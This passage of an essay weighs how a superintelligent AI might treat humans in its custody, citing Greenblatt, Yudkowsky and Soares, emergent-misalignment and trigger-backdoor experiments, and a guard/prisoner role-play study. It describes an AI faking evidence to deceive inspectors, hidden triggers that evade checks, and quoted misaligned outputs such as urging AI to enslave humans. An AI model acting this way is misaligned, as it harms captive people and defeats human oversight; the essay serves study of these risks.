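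Greenblatt replied that his argument doesn't need these diminishing returns. By slight caring he means that the AI would give up a little to avoid killing people who already exist. He thinks most humans would refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepts that an AI would spare no one if it cared only about the final arrangement of matter. The reader thought such restraint was a human habit and a bad fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results.

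The restraint Greenblatt describes is close to a shared norm, since it resembles an officer's refusal to do certain things to a prisoner under any circumstances. If an AI had this restraint, the premise that it shares no human norms would be at least partly false.

The reader also pointed out that if tiny preferences affect what an AI does, harmful ones will too. An AI trained as a personal assistant might want a world with lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant. As a custodian, it would then have a reason to keep people needing help.

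### Reasons that need no shared norms

When asked why an AI might have a slight motive to keep humans alive, Greenblatt guessed that about 40% of the chance came from the AI's own concern for people and the rest from possible deals with others who wanted humans to survive. An AI might later meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, and some of them might reward it for having spared its creators or distrust it for having killed them. It couldn't reverse an extinction, so keeping people alive would be a precaution that took few of its resources.

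How far this protects people depends on how the AI reasons. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will spare them only if it thinks someone may one day find out and respond. If it instead treats its own choice as a sign of what similar minds elsewhere will choose, it could spare its creators because it would rather live among AIs that show restraint. But the same reasoning could favour cruelty if the AI decided that ruthless minds were more likely to survive.

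Distant visitors would also find it hard to check how the AI had treated people. Georgia's prisons brought in dozens of extra officers on days when federal investigators came. A superintelligence could deceive visitors much more effectively, by faking evidence of happy humans or altering real people so that they always smiled. Yudkowsky has mentioned that it might also store copies of people's minds and sell them to aliens a billion years later, which Soares thinks most people would call death.

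Thompson looks for protection in what economists know about rulers and their subjects. He compares a superintelligence to feudal lords and autocrats, who were far stronger than the people they ruled but had reasons not to take everything. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only when people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI also cares little about the future.

AI custody already meets the first two conditions, so captives would depend entirely on the AI's patience. That patience would help them only if they produced something the AI wanted. If an AI wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, Thompson suggests they might pay it to do less damage, as neighbours might pay a factory to pollute less, but captives would have little to offer. Historical rulers also needed subjects to farm and fight, and had to worry about revolts, so using them as a model for a superintelligence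 with machines is optimistic.

### What language models pick up from people

Today's language models first learn by predicting human writing, so they might absorb some human attitudes along with the facts. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* uses a similar idea to argue that an AI trained to imitate people would very likely not wipe them out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. But many people have accepted prisons in which guards beat the inmates, so the argument is less reassuring about how an AI would treat people in its custody.

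Experiments show that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose example answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. After similar training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers about 50% of the time. The trained models claimed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer.

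Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or when users in the examples had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class. They therefore suspect the model responded to the apparent intention behind the answers. Someone who secretly plants flaws in another person's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model may have learned that connection from human writing.

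In another experiment, the researchers told one model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, which often came to include numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also gave malicious answers, especially to questions in the same format as the lists. The link between 666 and evil comes from human culture, so some of what the model learned may have come through human associations. Other researchers have found a "toxic persona" inside affected models, a pattern of activity that the bad training strengthens and that then appears in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues still regard the cause as an open question.

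A follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026), helps explain why the behaviour spreads. The researchers could confine a model's misbehaviour to the narrow task only by adding a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. General misalignment fitted the training examples better and was more stable when they disturbed the model. If this also applied to a custodian, training it to deceive captives about one thing might make it crueller in general.

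Good behaviour can spread as well. Betley and colleagues report that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from another subject. More worryingly, some models misbehaved only when the question contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so an inspector who never used the trigger would have missed the problem.

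### Language models as guards and prisoners

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had language models play guard and prisoner. In each conversation, one copy of a model played a guard whose goal was to keep order, and another played a prisoner who wanted either to escape or to get an extra hour in the yard. The guard wrote ten messages and the prisoner nine. The researchers sometimes made the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, and sometimes gave them no personality.

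They ran 200 scenarios ten times each, using five models. Two of the models, Mixtral and Mistral2, failed in 73% and 91% of their conversations, often because they lost track of which role they were playing, so the researchers excluded them. The other three produced these results:

| Model | Guard granted yard time | Guard allowed escape | Prisoner who wanted to escape never tried to persuade the guard |
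|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5.0% | 68.1% |
| Orca2 | 23.0% | 6.5% | 47.9% |

When the prisoner succeeded, it usually did so within its first three messages. This looks a little like a real prison, where an officer might allow a small favour but not an escape. But the guard gave up nothing by granting the yard time, and developers train such models to be agreeable, so the figures are weak evidence of mercy.

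Campedelli and colleagues also scored the messages automatically for toxicity, harassment and violence. The guard's personality had a strong effect on all three. Abusive language also appeared when the researchers assigned only the roles, without any personality. But some prompts mentioned the Stanford prison experiment, and some warned that the conversation might become abusive, which could have made the models more likely to write that kind of scene. Even without such hints, a model trained on many stories about brutal guards may write another because the setting suggests it.

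These results may have little bearing on a superintelligence. Campedelli and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 that could only produce words, and some could not keep track of whether they were guard or prisoner. Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. A future system might also learn much more from reinforcement and less from human text. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if an AI came to like free people, it would probably lose that preference once it began to examine and modify itself. Competition between AIs could have a similar effect if those that spent nothing on people grew faster than the rest.

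The experiments weaken the assumption that an AI must begin without any human attitudes. But if those attitudes could disappear as the AI became more capable, the cruel ones could disappear too.

### A partly human custodian

A custodian that kept some human norms could bring back much of the mercy and abuse that the previous comparison removed. If it felt pity, a captive could appeal to it. If it recognised a duty to keep people healthy, someone could point out that it had failed, as a lawyer can with a prison. But it might also have favourites, hold grudges or expect deference. Levi thought pity and brutality could exist in the same man at the same moment, and an AI trained on human writing would not necessarily keep only the pity.

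Slight malice can have as large an effect as slight kindness. In the earlier choice between a careful and a rough way to clear a building, the rough way causes 1,000 units of suffering. Suppose the careful way still uses 10 units of energy but the rough way now uses 11. An indifferent custodian will choose the careful way because it uses less energy. A custodian that slightly enjoys suffering, with a weight of −0.002, will treat the rough way as if it used only 11 − 2 = 9 units, and will spend the extra energy to hurt people.

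Human norms include beliefs about who deserves to suffer. A custodian that saw people only as material might hurt them for profit, but it would have no reason to think they deserved it. If it instead saw them as responsible for their actions, it might punish them and perhaps believe it was doing right. If it permanently held the values of the 2020s, it could continue long prison sentences and solitary confinement, which many societies now accept.

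A superintelligence with a grudge would also lack the limits that restrain cruel people. A violent officer gets tired, goes home and eventually retires, and a prisoner may get a transfer to another jail. The superintelligence could pursue its grudge without rest, and if every custodian were a copy of it, a transfer wouldn't help the captive.

Whether people should prefer such a custodian to an indifferent one depends on how likely and how bad its cruelty would be. By Greenblatt's estimates, an AI is about ten times as likely to have a slight motive to keep people alive as to have an active wish that leads it to kill many of them or do something equally bad. Suppose kindness were also ten times as likely as malice in a custodian that would keep people alive anyway. People would then be better off on average with an indifferent custodian if malice did more than ten times as much harm as kindness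 did good. Nobody knows the ratio of harm to good, but a superintelligence could probably find ways to hurt people that no guard has thought of.

Some human norms would be safer for an AI custodian to share than others. The kind of helper Christiano describes drops a plan when the creature it is trying to help objects. A custodian with that norm, and without anger, pride or favourites, might treat people better than most human staff do. But the same norm might soon lead it to stop holding people, because many of them would ask to leave.
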